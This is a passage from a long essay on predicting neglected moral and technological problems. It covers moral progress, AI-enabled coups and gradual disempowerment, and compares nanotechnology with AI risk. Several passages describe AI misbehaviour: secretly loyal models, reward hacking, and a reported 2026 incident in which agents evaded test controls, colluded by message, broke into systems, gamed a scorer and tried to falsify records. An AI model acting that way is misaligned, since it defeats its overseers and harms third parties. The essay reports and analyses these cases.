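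These studies cover a few decades at most, whereas MacAskill asked what people will condemn in several hundred years. They also cover only issues that pollsters had thought to ask about, and Strimling told Nautilus that arguments move opinion only if people are discussing the question. Still, the method doesn't require past polling on an issue, so a researcher could try it on a new one, such as how people should treat AI systems. It might also distinguish abolition from Prohibition better than Appiah's signs do, although that is a guess made with hindsight. Arguments from harm, fairness and liberty all supported abolition, while drinkers could answer the argument from harm with one from liberty.

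### Karnofsky's principles and Bentham's record

Another approach is to look for moral principles that have led people to the right answers early, and apply them to today's questions. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, argues for this in *Future-proof ethics* (2022). He thinks people went wrong in the past by relying on intuitions absorbed from their peers, which can be distorted by self-interest, fashion and disgust at unfamiliar people. He would rather derive moral judgements from a few principles that people can examine closely.

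Karnofsky proposes two principles. "Thin utilitarianism" requires a consistent scale for comparing every benefit and harm, an idea he bases on work by the economist John Harsanyi. On such a scale, enough small benefits can outweigh any harm. A reader of the forum copy of *Future-proof ethics* objected that this could mean letting someone be electrocuted to avoid interrupting a show that a very large crowd is enjoying. "Sentientism" makes sentience the test of who counts, for farm animals and reinforcement-learning programs alike. With this principle, a searcher can consider AI systems before anyone has campaigned for them, which Appiah's signs don't allow. Karnofsky has reservations about the system as a whole, and he keeps ordinary rules such as not deceiving people.

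As evidence that such principles work, Karnofsky cites Jeremy Bentham, a founder of utilitarianism who died in 1832. Bentham opposed slavery, supported equality for women, defended the right to divorce, and called for an end to the death penalty and the physical punishment of children. Karnofsky quotes this list from Wikipedia, and it contains only positions that have aged well. Bentham also spent years promoting the Panopticon, a prison whose inmates could never know whether a guard was watching them, and few people today would cite that as evidence that he was ahead of his time.

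Another reader brought up James Fitzjames Stephen, a judge and utilitarian who attacked John Stuart Mill's defence of women's rights, and wondered whether the famous utilitarians are famous partly because their ideas were later accepted, while others who argued for different things have been forgotten. To find out, someone would have to choose utilitarians and their opponents from the same period, without regard to later fame, and score all their positions.

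Karnofsky accepts that utilitarians could have been ahead of their time without utilitarianism being the reason. He suggests that people drawn to these principles may just be good at moral judgement, in which case their views today deserve serious weight. This claim is more modest, but it still depends on Bentham being typical of such people.

### Later generations may be wrong

All of these methods assume that later people will know better than we do. One of Karnofsky's readers imagined that an immortal totalitarian regime was about to take over the world. We could then easily predict what future people would believe, but this would give us no reason to believe it now. Another called Karnofsky's reasoning circular: we believe in moral progress because past people fall short of our standards, and then we use that belief to justify our standards. Someone from 1400 who saw the present might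 well conclude that morals had collapsed.

Strimling's results suggest that opinion tends to move towards views that people can defend in terms of harm, fairness and liberty. They don't settle whether this shift is progress, because anyone who thinks that authority and purity matter just as much could see a decline in the same data.

Karnofsky answered in *"Moral progress" vs. the simple passage of time* that by progress he means changes that you yourself would count as improvements, for instance because they result from better knowledge and reasoning, rather than whatever changes happen to come. The totalitarian regime's beliefs would not qualify. This is the best answer to the objection, but it means that a searcher who predicts later opinion also has to ask why people will change their minds and whether the reason is a good one.

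Later generations will sometimes judge better than we do. One reader pointed out that they know more facts and can see how earlier ideas turned out, as we can with Nazism. The same reader imagined a future in which people grow babies artificially, raise several for three months, keep the one they like best and painlessly kill the rest, and thought we should seriously consider that those people might be right. But it is hard to think of anything they would have learned that could justify this. If a searcher can name the fact or argument that would change people's minds, it can be assessed now. Otherwise, the prediction alone is a weak reason to change priorities.

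Two of Appiah's signs are useful even without predicting what later generations will think. If the defenders of a practice can give no moral reason for it and avoid finding out what it involves, that is a reason to doubt them today. These signs would not have helped with lynching, which people defended openly and with conviction. Critics of lynching had to check the defenders' claims, starting with whether the victims had committed any crime.

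## Tracing the side effects of a new technology

People develop a technology for its benefits, so somebody is usually already thinking about those, but side effects get less attention. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, observes that an innovation's benefits tend to be immediate and go to particular people, while its harms tend to be delayed, diffuse and unexpected.

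A searcher who follows Vaughan's advice to watch coming technologies can start by asking what each one will make cheap, and then which social arrangement works only because that thing is expensive. The searcher then follows the consequences for two or three steps and checks whether anyone is preparing for them.

Before digital music, record companies relied on copying being slow and the copies being poor. Computers would let listeners copy songs perfectly and almost for free, so listeners would buy fewer records and musicians would have to earn more of their living from concerts. Someone who had reasoned this way in 1990 would next have asked whether record companies and musicians had a plan. American record sales did roughly halve in the fifteen years after 1999.

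The chain should be short because every step is uncertain. If, for example, each step is 70% likely given the one before, a chain of three steps has a 34% chance of coming true and a chain of six has a 12% chance. Longer chains belong in full scenarios such as AI 2027, a detailed story published in 2025 about how AI might develop.

### Coups without soldiers

AI may make skilled, obedient labour cheap. The scarcity of such labour partly protects democracies from coups, because nobody can seize a country alone. Soldiers have to occupy the streets and officials have to carry out the new orders, and either group can refuse. In August 1991 Soviet hardliners sent tanks into Moscow, but an elite unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days.

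In 2025, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar described three ways AI could help a few people gain power. If AI systems could do the work of soldiers and officials, a head of government could replace both with systems loyal to one person. The head of an AI company could secretly train systems to obey him, and these might pass security tests, enter the armed forces and later act on his behalf. A few insiders could also keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them for planning, hacking or designing weapons.

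The three researchers also proposed that AI companies check their models for hidden loyalties, and that governments buy AI for critical systems from several suppliers so that no single developer could corrupt all of it. MacAskill included this in his 2025 list of highly neglected areas, which suggests that few people were working on it.

The first step is the most doubtful. Occupying a capital takes physical force, so an army would need large numbers of robots before its leaders could do without soldiers, and other people would probably notice the build-up. But plotters would only have to replace enough people that the rest could no longer stop them by refusing to take part. AI could even strengthen the protection that refusal provides, because a well-designed system would reliably reject an illegal order that a frightened soldier might obey. Much depends on whom developers train these systems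 to obey, which they can still change.

Plotters would also have to trust AI systems to seize power for them, with few people left to supervise the systems, and a misaligned system might keep the power for itself. This risk might deter a careful plotter, but a reckless one might go ahead, and the coup could become an AI takeover.

### Institutions that no longer need people

Cheap AI labour could also have a slower effect. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies and governments serve people fairly well partly because they need them. People influence these institutions openly, by voting and choosing what to buy, and less visibly, because firms need workers and states need taxpayers and soldiers. About 60% of US GDP pays for labour. States that needed educated workers and willing soldiers had a reason to build schools and extend political rights.

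Suppose AI comes to do most work better and more cheaply than people. Firms that insist on human staff then lose business to firms that don't. Employers and young people stop investing in skills that AI will soon have, which speeds up the change. As people earn less, they have less to spend, and firms have less reason to make what people want. Governments come to rely on taxes from AI profits, so they have less reason to listen to voters. AI companies can use their growing wealth to lobby against any attempt to stop this. The process could continue even if every AI system did what its owner wanted.

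In the milder outcome, people stay prosperous through shares or government payments but gradually lose their say over what the economy does. In the worse one, AI systems outcompete people for land and energy until they can't afford necessities. Wages might not give an early warning, because in Kulveit and colleagues' simplified model they rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete. The researchers wrote in January 2025 that nobody had a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

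In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that in such scenarios every feedback loop makes matters worse, and society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He expects people to organise for and against AI, and thinks the largest disruptions may come before advanced AI arrives, as people anticipate it. Kulveit and colleagues consider whether people would notice and resist, and answer that companies would use their wealth to sway both policy and opinion. This answer covers only the companies' side of the conflict. Jedlička's objection makes a smooth slide less likely, though workers could still lose.

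*How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes a new kind of corporation for AI agents, responds to the worry about disempowerment by arguing that people will still be able to vote and regulate AI. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes how people might lose power even if they can still vote. Each time an institution bypasses human judgement because it is slow and expensive, people lose some of the expertise they would need to challenge later decisions.

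Oil states offer a partial test, since their governments already get much of their revenue from oil rather than from their citizens' work. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) makes this comparison, but wrongly claims that most people in Saudi Arabia and Oman, as well as Venezuela, live in abject poverty. Saudi Arabia and Oman are fairly rich, and their rulers spend heavily on citizens while allowing them little political say. Both countries are closer to the milder outcome than the worse one. Norway also grew rich on oil and has remained a democracy, perhaps because its democratic institutions came first.

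The same paper recommends taxing AI use soon, while governments still have a reason to look after their citizens. The money could support people who lose their jobs. But a government that relied on this tax would still not need its citizens' work, which was the original problem.

Other researchers have tried to make the idea of gradual disempowerment more precise. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) presents it as a flowchart that runs from capable AI through job losses to people being unable to meet their basic needs. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have no realistic means of regaining their influence. The idea now has a small literature, but its central prediction is untested.

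### Nordmann's objection and Roache's answer

In *If and Then*, the philosopher Alfred Nordmann (2007) attacked reasoning of this kind in claims that nanotechnology would one day transform human bodies and minds. One such argument turns a remote possibility into a present duty. It starts with the fair question of whether withholding a treatment for ageing would amount to murder if people could conquer ageing. Then it drops the "if" and treats anyone who doubts that the research will succeed as complicit in murder.

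Nordmann worries mainly that ethical concern is scarce, so people who devote it to incredible futures have less for the technologies already changing their lives. He contrasts this with the response to global warming, where people first checked that the trend was real and then looked for ways to slow it, and nobody called for an ethics of life under water.

He also distrusts extrapolation. One of his examples is a workshop on devices that let paralysed people spell out words by concentrating. The devices' speed had risen from 2 bits a minute in 2002 to 40 bits, or about five letters, in 2006. According to the workshop's draft minutes, at a similar rate of progress they might approach the speed of natural speech by 2020.

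That date depends on what "a similar rate" means. If the speed had kept multiplying by the same factor each year, it would have reached ordinary speech (about 150 words, or 6,000 bits, a minute) around 2013. If it had kept rising by the same amount each year, it would have reached only about 170 bits, or four words, a minute by 2020. Actual progress fell between the two. Nordmann was right to distrust the date, but the goal was less remote than he thought. In 2023 two Californian teams reported implants that turned attempted speech into text at 62 and 78 words a minute, up to about half the speed of conversation.

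Rebecca Roache, also a philosopher, answered him in 2008. She argued that a ban on speculation would leave scientific progress without ethical guidance and rule out some of the most important work in ethics. In her view, people should work on whatever is most valuable, and a terrible enough outcome can be worth preparing for even if it is unlikely.

Roache's rule is better for dividing attention because it lets present and future problems be compared on the same terms. But it requires an estimate of how likely an outcome is, and Nordmann complains that speculators neglect this likelihood. Multiplying an enormous harm by a tiny, invented probability causes the same trouble here as it did with insects and computer programs. Armin Grunwald takes a position between Roache's and Nordmann's. He accepts speculation about future technologies as exploratory philosophy, provided that people clarify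 what kind of knowledge it rests on, but he would not call it applied ethics.

Searchers can answer much of Nordmann's objection by continuing to treat the "if" as an assumption and saying what would show that it was coming true. For AI-enabled coups, one sign would be an army that let AI systems carry out orders with no person able to refuse.

### How well people foresee side effects

Luke Muehlhauser, a researcher who has worked on AI risk, tracked down many old predictions about technology and gave his impressions in *Futurism's Track Record*. He thinks futurists judged what was technically feasible far better than the educated opinion of their day, though they often expected technologies too soon. He also thinks that neither they nor anyone else showed much ability to predict long-term social consequences. He noted that he had not done a systematic survey, which would be expensive.

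One reader gave the example of airships. Writers imagined them long before anyone built one, but wrongly expected them to capture cities and sink navies. Another reader defended the forecasters by citing Murray Leinster's 1946 story "A Logic Named Joe", which describes networked home computers and something like a search engine. Someone replied that pulp magazines printed so many stories that almost any invention would match one of them.

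If Muehlhauser is right, searchers can trust their judgement about what a technology will make cheap more than their predictions of what will follow. This is a weakness in the procedure, because the neglected problem usually lies among those later effects.

In 2020 the organisers of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, required everyone who submitted a paper to describe its possible good and bad effects on society. *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos, 2021) analysed 300 of these statements, taken in random order from the conference's 1,899 papers.

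Some researchers worked through a specific case, such as how their method might affect parole decisions. Others named a broad field without explaining what would happen in it, or wrote that the effects depended on the application. Some listed only benefits. When researchers did discuss possible harms, they often described technical failures, such as an algorithm that might give wrong answers if its assumptions failed, and only hinted at what this would mean for society.

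Few researchers seem to have put much effort into their statements. The conference's organisers reported that most statements were about 100 words long and that about 9% of submissions had none. In a separate survey of 50 researchers, most of whom had submitted papers, the majority had spent less than two hours on the statement, and respondents tended to see it as a burden. The rules allowed researchers to write that their work had no foreseeable consequences for society.

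The statements are therefore weak evidence about how well people can foresee side effects when they try hard. Nanayakkara and colleagues also studied only what researchers wrote, not whether it came true. Six years later, somebody could check at least the more specific predictions.

### The Collingridge dilemma

Foresight is unreliable, but waiting for side effects to appear makes them harder to control, as David Collingridge, who studied technology policy, argued in 1980. Early on, people can control a technology but don't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are apparent, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). In his example, car manufacturers could easily have changed their designs in 1908, but nobody could foresee the air pollution cars would cause. By the time the pollution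 was obvious, millions of people depended on cars.

The dilemma is less severe than it sounds. *Social Control of Technological Risks* finds that industrial democracies have managed many technological risks well over the past few decades, often because a new technology caused a familiar kind of harm. For example, chemists already know what the exhaust from a new engine does.

Collingridge considered nuclear power an especially strong case of his dilemma, yet it has done far less damage than many people feared. The article cites a projection of about 4,000 early deaths from radiation after the 1986 Chernobyl disaster, compared with an estimated 13,200 deaths from American coal-fired power stations in 2010 alone. It is hard to say whether the fears were mistaken, because they are part of the reason engineers built so many safeguards into reactors.

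Harms have been harder to control when they depend on how people and governments respond to a technology, or when the technology has many loosely defined uses. Both conditions apply to AI-enabled coups and gradual disempowerment, so past success in controlling the harms from exhaust fumes and reactors is only mildly reassuring.

Collingridge advised keeping options open, avoiding reliance on any one technology and favouring decisions that people can correct later. Buying critical AI systems from several suppliers follows this advice, and might be worth the cost even if coups are less likely than Davidson and his co-authors fear. Gradual disempowerment is harder to guard against in this way, because nobody knows when it would become hard to reverse, and each firm that replaces a worker has an ordinary business reason for doing so.

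## Why the same reasoning fared differently for nanotechnology and AI

Around 2000, people who worried about human extinction were especially afraid of molecular manufacturing, in which tiny machines would build objects atom by atom, and of AI more intelligent than people. The arguments for worrying about the two technologies were similar, and anyone tracing the side effects of new technologies would probably have listed both. Companies now spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on AI, while one of the leading teams in molecular manufacturing places carbon atoms on a surface two at a time.

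### Two similar arguments

The American engineer K. Eric Drexler described molecular manufacturing in *Engines of Creation* (1986). Chemists normally mix substances and let the molecules collide at random. Drexler instead imagined machines much smaller than a living cell that would hold reactive molecules and press them together at chosen points. Enough of these machines could make almost any object, including more of themselves.

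Drexler worried about machines that could copy themselves. He calculated that if one machine and all its copies each made a new copy every 1,000 seconds, there would be over 68 billion after ten hours (36 doublings), and within two days they would outweigh the Earth unless they ran out of raw materials first. He used the name "grey goo" for a mass of escaped replicators that used living things as raw material.

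I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked on codebreaking with Alan Turing, made a similar argument about AI in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could then design an even better one. Good called this an "intelligence explosion" and thought the first such machine would more likely than not be built before the end of the century. He wrote that it would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

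Good's process could also level off. Suppose each machine designs a successor 10% better than itself. After fifty generations, the machines are over a hundred times better than the first. If the gains instead halve each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, no machine is ever more than about 21% better than the first.

Others explained why a machine might not be docile. The mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in 1960 that people should be quite sure the purpose they give a machine is the one they really want. In 2003 Nick Bostrom gave the example of a superintelligent AI that turns the Earth into paperclips because someone told it to make them. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that almost any goal would give an AI system a reason to acquire resources and avoid being switched off.

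In both cases, a technology that broke no known law of physics would be enormously powerful, help produce more of itself, and arrive in a world that had not prepared for it.

Yudkowsky, who later founded LessWrong, at first worried more about nanotechnology than about AI. In 1999, when he was about twenty, he guessed that molecular manufacturing would arrive by 2010. He thought somebody was virtually certain to misuse it, perhaps destroying the planet, and he hoped people would build a superintelligent AI first. In 2000 he co-founded an institute to build one, but he soon came to think that the AI itself might cause the catastrophe. His critics still cite the missed date when discussing his AI forecasts.

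Bostrom also ranked nanotechnology high. In *Existential Risks* (2002), he listed possible causes of extinction roughly in order of how likely he thought they were, and put deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first, ahead of nuclear war and badly programmed superintelligence.

In July 2008, participants at a conference on global catastrophic risks in Oxford answered an informal survey. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*, reported their median estimates of the chance of various disasters before 2100:

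| Disaster | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons made with molecular nanotechnology | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| Worst engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| Nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| Worst nanotechnology accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |

Participants gave nanotechnological weapons and superintelligent AI the same chance of causing extinction, five times the figure for nuclear war. They seem to have thought that a disaster killing a million people was more likely to end in extinction if AI caused it, since their extinction figure was half their million-death figure for AI but only a fifth for the weapons.

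These numbers show little more than what one group of interested people believed. Sandberg and Bostrom did not report how many people replied, and they left out blank answers, although some blanks may have meant zero. They advised readers to treat the results with caution.

### Drexler's retreat from grey goo

The survey's low figure for accidents matches a change in Drexler's view. In June 2004 he and Chris Phoenix published a paper arguing that molecular manufacturing did not need self-replicating machines. They argued that a desktop factory with tiny fixed parts would be simpler and more efficient, and would be unable to move around on its own. Drexler (2004) called the grey goo scenario "an obsolete distraction" in *You have been 'grey gooed'*.

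He still held that runaway replication was physically possible. But it would take difficult engineering, and nobody had a reason to do the work. He thought the main danger was what people would choose to do with the technology while competing for wealth and power. His retreat therefore removed most of the case for fearing an accident but did not weaken the case for fearing weapons.

### Trying to place carbon on diamond

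Nobody could make the weapons unless the chemistry worked. In the early 2000s Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, two American researchers who followed Drexler's ideas, started the Nanofactory Collaboration to build a molecular factory. They planned to build it from diamond and similar materials, because a machine that positions single atoms has to be very stiff.

Their roadmap had four stages. They would first show that a tool could place carbon atoms on diamond, then assemble complicated structures, then run huge numbers of tools in parallel, and finally build a factory that could make many products, including another factory. They expected to complete the first three stages by 2023 and to have nanofactories on sale by 2030.

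The tool they studied most was a small cage of carbon atoms with two germanium atoms at the tip holding a pair of carbon atoms. A machine would lower the tool until the pair bonded to the diamond, then pull the tool away and leave the pair behind. At this scale the machine can't simply let go of the pair, so it has to break the pair's bonds to the tool without breaking its bonds to the diamond.

In 2004 David Mann, Jingping Peng, Freitas and Merkle published a simulation of this. The pair bonded to the diamond easily, but it usually came off with the tool when the tool pulled away, because that required less energy than staying on the diamond. The germanium tool failed in four runs out of five, and a silicon version failed every time.

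Peng, Freitas and colleagues disputed those failures in *Theoretical Analysis of Diamond Mechanosynthesis. Part III* (2006). They moved the tool in small steps and calculated the forces on the atoms from quantum mechanics. This took over 100,000 hours of processor time, according to the Foresight Institute, which Drexler founded. In these simulations, the germanium tool worked at up to room temperature, while the silicon one worked at about −193°C but was uncontrollable at room temperature. The germanium tool could also place a second pair nearby and fit a third between them, if it was positioned to within a fraction of an atom's width.

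The later simulation was more careful, but only an experiment could settle the matter. The collaboration's only experimental group was Philip Moriarty's at the University of Nottingham. Moriarty had publicly criticised the proposals in 2004, before he agreed to test them. His group began work on diamond in 2008, and after ten months it had only a few poorly resolved images of the surface. Without a clear image, nobody could tell whether a carbon pair had landed in the right place.

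Part of the trouble was that the microscope's tip loses its shape in use. On silicon, researchers can restore the tip by pressing it gently into the surface. Diamond is too hard for this, so they had to move the tip to a piece of metal, repair it there and move it back. High-quality diamond surfaces are also hard to prepare. Moriarty's group switched to silicon, where it operated a tiny mechanical switch. The collaboration gradually ended in the early 2010s without completing the first stage of its roadmap.

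Freitas and Merkle kept working on the problem of the tip, and they are among the co-authors of three recent papers from CBN Nano Technologies, an Ottawa company, that describe a way round it. A scanning tunneling microscope normally moves a sharp needle over a flat surface. *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* (Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues, 2025) describes the reverse arrangement, in which a flat silicon chip moves over specially made molecules standing on a surface. Each molecule acts as a tip of known structure, and after one reaction the researchers can move on to a fresh one. They removed a chosen hydrogen atom from the chip in 27 of 28 trials.

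The company then placed carbon. In *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026) covered silicon with hydrogen, cleared two neighbouring sites and pressed a pair of carbon atoms onto them. This worked in 184 of 197 attempts, or 93%. They drew an X with nine pairs and extended some pairs into chains of four atoms. In *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026) used bare silicon. They deposited a pair in only 107 of 197 attempts, and could perform at most about five operations in a row before the results became too unpredictable.

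These results revive part of the original idea, but they are a long way from a factory. Cowie and colleagues' most complicated sequence has four steps, with success rates of 93%, 97%, 92% and 84%, so all four would succeed about 70% of the time. A sequence of a hundred steps at 93% each would succeed about once in a thousand attempts. Correcting mistakes would help, and Blue and colleagues removed some stray silicon atoms. The carbon went onto silicon rather than diamond, at about four degrees above absolute zero. No other laboratory seems to have repeated the work yet.

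### Did politics stop the research?

Some of Drexler's supporters say the field stalled because scientists and officials denied it funding. The US government set up a nanotechnology programme in 2000 that was soon spending about a billion dollars a year, mostly on new materials, electronics and other work unrelated to molecular factories. Researchers who wanted this money had a reason to avoid being associated with grey goo. Richard Smalley, a Nobel-winning chemist who championed the programme, argued publicly that Drexler's machines could never work because their fingers would be too fat and too sticky to handle single atoms.

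In a 2004 article, Drexler complained that denial and polarisation had hindered research, but he did not mention funding. The engineer J. Storrs Hall later made the stronger charge that established scientists had taken over both the name "nanotechnology" and the money.

This is probably partly right. In 2006 a committee of the US National Research Council concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict what molecular manufacturing would achieve, and recommended paying for experiments, but few followed. Ten months of work by one group is also a weak test of such an ambitious idea, and the Canadian results came from a company with a large team and money from its parent firm and the Canadian government.

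But politics can't explain why the Nottingham images were blurred, or why private investors, who did not need Smalley's approval, stayed away. AI also had powerful critics. The British government cut support for it after a damning review by the mathematician James Lighthill in 1973, and American funding fell sharply more than once. AI research recovered partly because people found profitable uses for it.

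### What was visible by 2000, 2010 and 2015

| By | Molecular manufacturing | AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | IBM researchers had spelled the company's name with 35 xenon atoms. There were no products. | A computer had beaten the world chess champion, and banks used neural networks to read cheques. |
| 2010 | Researchers had simulated placing carbon on diamond, and the Nottingham group had given up on diamond. | Speech recognition, spam filters and online recommendations made money, but each system did one narrow task. |
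| 2015 | A few laboratories were experimenting on silicon. There were still no products. | The best error rate on a standard image-recognition test had fallen from 28% to under 4% in five years. Google had bought the AI company DeepMind for a reported $500 million or so. |

In 2000 the difference between the two fields was small. AI had a chess program, which was hardly a prototype of general intelligence. Nanotechnology had the letters IBM spelled with atoms, but the researchers had only slid those atoms across a surface, without making the strong bonds that hold a solid object together, so this was hardly a prototype of a factory. AI had some paying customers, but it also had a record of decades of broken promises, and Good's deadline was about to pass.

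By 2010 a careful observer could have noticed that people were making money from AI and that molecular manufacturing had not got past its first step, but would still have had little reason to expect general AI soon. The evidence became much clearer over the next five years, because the same kind of neural network was improving at images, speech and games. In 2015 DeepMind reported that one program had learned to play 49 Atari games, many of them at the level of a professional games tester.

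Measurements of AI progress later improved. In 2025 METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported that the length of software tasks AI could complete, measured by how long they take a skilled person, had doubled about every seven months since 2019. No one has charted a comparable trend for molecular manufacturing.

### Evidence about misalignment

All of this evidence is about capability. A program can get better at labelling pictures without becoming more likely to act against its users, and rising investment shows only that investors expect AI to be useful. In 2015 the case for worrying about misalignment still rested mostly on argument.

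The first experimental evidence came from toy examples. About a decade ago, an AI system playing a boat-racing game learned to collect the same targets over and over instead of finishing the race, because this earned more points. Researchers call this reward hacking.

A much more serious case came in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing whether its models could exploit software flaws. The models had weaker safeguards than its public products, and OpenAI had meant to keep them off the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents, mostly running on an unreleased research model, got round these controls, exchanged messages without permission, and broke into systems belonging to OpenAI and to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

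METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated independently. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the message board to help each other cheat, and 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. In their written reasoning, they most often gave the aim of finding out how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. Most had already obtained the right answers by cheating but wrongly expected the scorer to reject them.

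The agents' success in breaking into well-defended systems is evidence of capability, but a human hacker working under orders could have used the same skills. The evidence of misalignment is that nobody had ordered the attack, and some agents went ahead after writing in their reasoning that it was probably unauthorised.

OpenAI attributes the behaviour partly to training, which had rewarded similar cheating, and partly to tasks that may have had no solution. Its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. Some agents stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting passwords and access for the group. This resembles Omohundro's prediction that systems with quite different goals would all seek resources.

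The incident supports a central part of the early argument, that a capable system may pursue what its training rewarded instead of what its developers intended. It does not show that the agents wanted lasting power or meant to escape human control. Greenblatt reports that they tried to falsify records of their actions but only rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people, and his summary covers little beyond one week in July. Nothing comparable has happened with grey goo, because nobody has built a replicator that could escape.

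### Checks for the next candidate

Someone assessing a new technological risk can ask whether a prototype performs the step on which the argument depends. For nanotechnology, a tool that reliably placed carbon on diamond would have met this test, whereas a picture of a molecular factory would not. But it is easy to make the test too strict. In 2015 no AI system could design a better one in the way Good imagined, so anyone who required a demonstration of self-improvement would have dismissed the risk from AI as well.

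It also helps to ask whether the intermediate steps make money. Speech recognition was worth buying long before general-purpose AI existed, and the income paid for further research. By contrast, a machine that places carbon atoms correctly half the time has no obvious customers.

A measurable trend is useful if it tracks the ability that matters. Yudkowsky's 1999 forecast drew on a run of impressive laboratory results, but a list of successes doesn't show how fast anyone is approaching the goal. The image-recognition test showed the rate of progress better because its task was the same every year.

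Drexler's 2004 article suggests also checking whether anyone has a reason to build the dangerous version of a technology. He could think of no reason to build a free-living replicator. But companies have an obvious reason to build AI agents that work for a long time without supervision and don't give up easily. Persistence was one of the causes of the Hugging Face incident.

The checks can fail in both directions. Nuclear weapons would have failed them in early 1939, when physicists had just discovered fission and had no working chain reaction, no profitable products and no trend to extrapolate. Yet the United States dropped two atomic bombs six years later, after a government at war had spent about $2 billion without waiting for customers. Supersonic airliners would have passed the checks by 1970. They had flying prototypes, a profitable industry behind them and decades of rising aircraft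 speeds, but airlines today fly no faster than they did then.

These checks are therefore better for judging how soon a technology may arrive than for deciding whether it deserves attention. They also provide no evidence about misalignment. To assess that, a searcher would need a small example of the predicted failure, such as the boat game, and people who began working on AI safety in 2000 had no such example.

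### Dormant, not refuted

Nobody has shown that molecular factories are impossible. Living cells contain ribosomes, molecular machines that assemble proteins from smaller molecules, so some version of the idea clearly works. It is much less clear whether stiff artificial machines could build a wide range of products quickly and cheaply.

In 2022 Ben Snodin, who had done about nine months of full-time research on advanced nanotechnology, put the chance that it is feasible at all between 20% and 70%. He guessed that it had a 1–2% chance of arriving by 2040 if transformative AI (AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did) does not come first, and a 4–5% chance overall. Assuming the technology is feasible, his median estimate for its arrival was 2110. He stressed that all these figures were rough and unstable.

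By Snodin's estimates, much of the chance of nanotechnology by 2040 comes from AI speeding up the research. Yudkowsky now describes nanotechnology as one way a superintelligent AI might kill everyone. Whether this is plausible depends largely on what is holding the research back. Very capable AI could help enormously if the obstacle is a shortage of good designs. But the Nottingham group's experience suggests that the obstacle is the slow work of preparing samples, repairing equipment and finding out why an experiment failed, and AI would help less with that until it could run laboratories itself. The case for worrying about AI doesn't depend on which obstacle it is, since a hostile system could do great harm by other means.

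A 1–2% chance is well above roughly one in a thousand, the level below which Sebo ignores possibilities. Snodin thought at most half a full-time post had gone into planning for advanced nanotechnology over the previous five years, and suggested that two or three people spend at least half their time on this planning. He did not want anyone to speed up the technology, because it might do great harm. Bostrom has described how the case for funding nanotechnology can reverse as one considers more arguments.

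Snodin also expected a long period of development with clear warning signs. The Canadian experiments may be an early sign, although he thought building with proteins or DNA was more promising than using microscopes. Having two or three people monitor the field seems a reasonable response to odds like these. The case for a larger effort would be much stronger if a laboratory reliably built structures of a thousand atoms at room temperature.

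## Writing detailed scenarios to find overlooked AI risks

A chain of guesses about a technology's side effects is unlikely to come true if it runs past two or three steps, so there is good reason to stop there. People who write scenarios continue for dozens of steps because they hope that working out the story in detail will show them a problem they would otherwise have missed. They accept that the story as a whole will probably be wrong.

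The writer starts from a date, usually the present, and moves forward a few months or a year at a time. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later worked on scenario planning at OpenAI, did this in *What 2026 looks like* (2021). He wrote a history of 2022, then wrote a history of 2023 assuming the events of the first had happened, and continued this way to 2026.

At each step, the writer describes what each of the main actors knows and does, including AI companies, governments and the AI systems themselves. *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, published by the AI forecasting nonprofit that Kokotajlo now runs, the AI Futures Project, recommends asking what happens next and whether every actor has already done what best serves its interests. The second question helps the writer notice when a government in the story signs a treaty and then never looks for a way out of it. One reader objected that some leaders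 act on ego or whim, so a writer who assumes governments are rational will misjudge what they will do.

The writer notes each point where the story requires a decision that nobody has prepared for. The table lists such decisions for three events in *AI 2027* (2025), by Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues. The last column is illustrative.

| When | What happens | Who knows | Unprepared decision |
|---|---|---|---|
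| Early 2027 | China steals the leading American company's best AI model | The company and both governments | How to respond to the theft |
| Late 2027 | Staff find signs that a newer AI is sabotaging safety research | A few insiders, until someone leaks a memo to the press | Who can order a pause, and on what evidence |
| 2028 | The US and China agree to put a jointly approved AI on new chips that can run nothing else | Both governments, but neither knows that its own AI is misaligned | How to check what the AI will pursue |

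Other people then criticise the draft. *Vignettes workshop* (Kokotajlo, 2021) describes a plan for participants to write future histories, read each other's, challenge whatever seemed implausible ("Wouldn't the US government do something at that point?"), revise them and repeat.

### Giving each actor to a different person

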